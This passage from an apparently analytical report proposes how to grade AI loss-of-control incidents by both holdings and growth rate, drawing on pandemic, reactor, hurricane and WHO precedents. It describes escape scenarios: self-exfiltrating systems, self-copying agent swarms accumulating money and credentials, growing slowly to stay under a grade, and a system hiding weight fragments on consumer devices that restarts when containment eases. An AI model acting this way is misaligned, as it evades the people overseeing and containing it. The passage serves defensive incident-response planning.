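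| Accidental, fast | Cascade event: a failure spreads among AI systems faster than people can follow, like a flash crash | Emergent autonomous dynamics: entrenched systems reinforce one another's behaviour across several sectors |
| Accidental, slow | Degraded oversight: people still have a straightforward way to regain control | Slow capture: over years, society comes to depend on AI and loses the skills to do without it |

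Entrenchment is the closest of these measures to holdings, although it also covers dependence on AI systems that have taken no resources. Speed is related to growth rate but differs from it, since a flash crash can unfold in minutes without any system gaining resources. Combining speed with coupling is also awkward, because Gruetzemacher describes a cascade event as fast but spreading among loosely coupled systems.

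The framework has other gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. The boundaries between classes are unclear. The framework also leaves out detection and verification, so it doesn't explain how responders would tell an adversarial incident from an accidental one, which they would have to do before choosing a matrix.

### Speed in adversarial incidents

The adversarial matrix has no axis for speed, but there is a good case for adding one. The length of the self-exfiltration window depends on how quickly the system can set up backups. A system that needs a month to set up a second site gives defenders far more time to respond than one that needs an hour.

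Speed also determines how soon an incident moves to a worse cell. A small group of self-copying agents would start as a nuisance rogue and could grow into a swarm. If the group began with $10,000 and doubled its money every 3 days, it would reach $1 billion in 50 days. If it doubled its money every 90 days, it would take more than four years. The matrix puts the group in the same cell at either growth rate.

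The best reason for leaving speed out of a scale is that an adversary can keep its grade low by growing slowly. Capability may also partly substitute for speed, because a more capable system can presumably expand faster. But a swarm of agents with modest capabilities could grow quickly just because vulnerable servers are plentiful.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists intent and speed separately. Loss of control can be intentional or unintentional, and it can come from a quick takeover or from a gradual build-up of threats and vulnerabilities. The list does not tie speed to accidents. A reasonable rule for adversarial incidents would let fast growth raise the grade but not let slow growth lower it.

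### Influenza pandemics

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already assesses influenza by both how serious the illness is and how easily the virus spreads. According to its *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)*, officials use the combination to decide which actions to recommend.

*Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) scores clinical severity from 1 to 7 and transmissibility from 1 to 5. The 2009 pandemic scored 2 for severity and 3 for transmissibility, while the 1918 pandemic was near the top on both. Earlier assessments had relied on the case-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. But deaths can come weeks after infection, and the ratio doesn't show how many people will miss work or need a doctor.

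Early in a pandemic, when data are poor, officials use only two levels on each axis. Early data can also overstate severity, because severe cases are more likely to be noticed. In the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, 0.3% of confirmed American cases were fatal, about ten times the later estimate. Reed and colleagues therefore set the midpoint for the case-fatality ratio ten times higher in the early assessment than in the later one. An AI incident scale could likewise require a higher growth rate for each level in the first days, when a widening search tends to exaggerate growth.

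The two axes are useful because they call for different actions. If an illness is severe, health officials may offer early treatment to everyone who gets it. If it is mild but spreads easily, they may focus on slowing transmission and preparing for absences from schools and workplaces. Similarly, responders might freeze accounts and protect likely victims if an AI system has large holdings, and cut off its supply of servers if it is growing fast.

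Overall scores can still hide important differences. The 2009 flu pandemic scored 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity among people under 18, but 2 and 4 among people over 65. Similarly, an AI system's money might stay the same while its stolen credentials multiply, so graders may need to score each kind of resource separately.

However, the CDC's transmissibility axis measures how far a virus is likely to spread, not how soon. It uses figures such as R₀ and the share of a community that falls ill. The expected death rate for the whole pandemic is the share of people infected times the share of infected people who die. The framework is therefore a precedent for keeping two measures separate, but not for using doubling time as one of them.

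### Nuclear reactors

The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a reactor that shuts down automatically, or "trips", if its neutron flux is too high or doubling too quickly. The doubling-time trip protects the reactor during start-up. Operators can switch it off above about 10% of full power, and other trips take over. One of those responds to the flux's rate of change, and operators can't switch it off in the same way.

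Older reactors have similar arrangements. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, describes one trip for high power and another for a high start-up rate. The start-up trip works only between 0.0001% and 15% of full power. Below that range, there are too few neutrons to count reliably, so the instrument could give false readings. Above 15%, the high-power trip and the reactor's own physical feedback provide enough protection.

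NRC's *Reactor Trip System Instrumentation* gives one plant's allowable values as 112.3% of rated power for the high-flux trip and 6.3% for the trip on a rapid rise, with a time constant of at least two seconds. Roughly speaking, a jump of 6.3% of rated power within a couple of seconds shuts the reactor down even if total power is normal.

In all of these reactors, either power or growth can trigger a shutdown by itself, and the two aren't combined into a single score. An AI incident scale could follow the same rule by taking whichever level is higher, which would put both A and B at Level 4. This would ensure that someone looked at both, but the duty officer wouldn't know from the level which to handle first. Reactors don't have this problem because their control rods can respond to every trip.

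The NRC manual also describes a way to catch growth without calculating a rate. The high-power limit is set about ten percentage points above the reactor's current power, up to a maximum of 106.5%. Operators must press a button to raise the limit each time as they increase power, so an unplanned rise soon hits it. AI developers could set similar limits on each agent's computing power and require a person to approve every increase. This would work only on machines the developer controlled, so it would not help with a system that had already escaped.

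### Hurricanes

A hurricane's category depends on its wind speed "at the indicated time", according to the National Hurricane Center's *Glossary of NHC Terms*. The glossary defines rapid intensification separately, as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots (35 mph) in 24 hours. It lists no warning for rapid intensification. Forecasters instead issue a hurricane warning based on the winds they expect and the time people need to prepare.

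Forecasters issue a hurricane warning 36 hours before they expect tropical-storm-force winds, because preparations become difficult once those winds arrive. A hurricane watch comes 48 hours ahead and means hurricane conditions are possible, whereas a warning means forecasters expect them. These lead times allow for the time people need to respond. Rapid intensification matters because it can make the forecast much worse when little of that time is left.

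Hurricane Helene in 2024 is an example. The Congressional Research Service's *Hurricane Rapid Intensification* (2024) reports that Helene's winds rose from 45 to 80 mph in 24 hours, and that it made landfall at 140 mph less than 36 hours later. Helene was a Category 1 hurricane at 80 mph and a Category 4 at 140 mph. Officials who prepared for a Category 1 hurricane would have prepared for a much weaker storm than the one that made landfall.

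The same report notes that rapid intensification leaves less time to prepare when it happens near the coast than far offshore. Similarly, an AI system's growth is more urgent near the critical level. AI incidents are much harder to forecast than storms, though. Meteorologists can check their predictions against decades of storms, and their errors during rapid intensification declined between 2000 and 2020. Nobody has a comparable record for unsanctioned AI systems.

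### Diseases that count from the first case

For some diseases, health authorities don't wait to measure the number of cases or its growth. The World Health Organization's (WHO's) *International Health Regulations (2005)* require countries to report any case of smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), or human influenza of a new subtype. WHO's *IHR Brief 2* specifies that a single case is enough, whatever the context.

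Other events require a report if they meet at least two of four criteria:

- The public health impact is serious.
- The event is unusual or unexpected.
- There is a significant risk of international spread.
- There is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

An event may count as serious even if "no or very few human cases" have been identified. If it meets fewer than two criteria, the country reassesses it when more information becomes available.

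These rules rely on what is already known about a disease instead of a measured growth rate. Officials know what smallpox can do, so waiting for a second case would teach them little of use. An AI scale could have a similar list, with entries such as stolen weights of a frontier model or an agent that has made a working copy of itself on an outside machine. Gomez and colleagues' immediate-escalation criterion already works this way for stolen weights.

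Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. WHO could draw on long experience with smallpox and polio, but people have little experience with escaped AI systems, whose abilities change within months. Replicating onto one badly protected server might be alarming in one year and routine in another. WHO's fixed list is also easier to defend because its rules trigger a report rather than a lockdown, so an unnecessary entry leads only to a few phone calls.

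### False alarms from tiny systems

One objection to including growth is that tiny systems would overwhelm responders with false alarms. An agent that starts two helper programs triples its numbers in seconds, but most such agents will be doing something harmless. A grade based on projected holdings has the same problem, because projecting that growth rate over a month gives an absurdly large number.

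The simplest remedy is a minimum size, like the reactor's 0.0001% of full power, but it leaves defenders less time to act. Suppose the critical level is 2,000 copies and graders ignore growth in any system with fewer than 20. If a system starts with one copy and grows exponentially, 39% of the time it takes to reach the critical level passes before it reaches the minimum, however fast it grows. Those first copies are also the easiest to remove.

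Another remedy is to wait and see whether growth continues. The CDC applies its framework only once a new virus shows sustained person-to-person spread. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 small systems that aren't growing quickly, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to do so on any given day. That would produce 50 false alarms a day on average. If graders required three such days in a row, and the errors were independent, there would be an average of one false alarm every eight days.

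For System B, waiting two more days would allow 59% more growth, which seems acceptable. For a system that doubled every hour, the same wait would be disastrous. A persistence test should therefore measure time in doublings rather than days. The test would still miss some errors, because a widening search can make a static system seem to grow several days in a row. Requiring agreement between independent counts would help. In the reactors that the NRC manual describes, at least two of four channels must show a problem with the same measurement before the reactor trips.

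Responders could apply a minimum size and a persistence test to ordinary incidents, but keep a short list of exceptions, such as stolen frontier weights, that get attention at once. For other small, fast-growing systems, they could issue the equivalent of a hurricane watch, which calls for preparation and closer monitoring but not yet for drastic action.

### Lasting damage after growth stops

The opposite objection is that a grade that includes growth falls too easily. On day 14, System B holds $254,000. With a 45-day response delay and continued growth, its projected holdings are $8.3 billion. If growth stops that day, the projection drops to $254,000 and the grade falls from Level 6 to Level 2, although B's holdings haven't changed. Anyone who looked up the incident later would see it graded as minor.

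Graders can solve part of this problem by recording the highest grade as well as the current one. They could also correct the record afterwards, so that an early overestimate doesn't remain as the peak. Meteorologists make this kind of correction after each storm, when they use all the available data to compile a "best track" of its position and strength at six-hour intervals. These figures may differ from those they announced at the time. For a record of harm, the peak should be what the system actually held, not what graders once projected. If defenders stopped B on day 14, its peak would be $254,000 rather than the projected $8.3 billion.

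A grade that triggers a response should not fall just because growth has stopped. Hurricane warnings can remain in effect after winds have dropped below hurricane force if the water is still dangerous. Gruetzemacher would keep containment in place until defenders have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it too soon returns them to where they started. In one of the paper's examples, a system has hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when reports suggest that containment is being relaxed. Until then, the system's measured growth rate would be zero.

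Even the highest grade an incident reaches doesn't show how much damage remains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that late action may prevent further harm without reversing what has already spread. Stix and colleagues, in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, call for research on incidents in which severity and persistence differ, such as those that do little harm but are very hard to end. A system that held $10 million and returned it all may have a higher peak grade than one that published a hospital's patient records, even though only the second did harm that can't be undone.

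An incident record could therefore list what defenders have not yet recovered or repaired, and the incident would stay open until the list was empty or someone had accepted the remaining losses. After 13 July, the list would have included the stolen key to OpenAI's package store, if anyone had noticed the theft.
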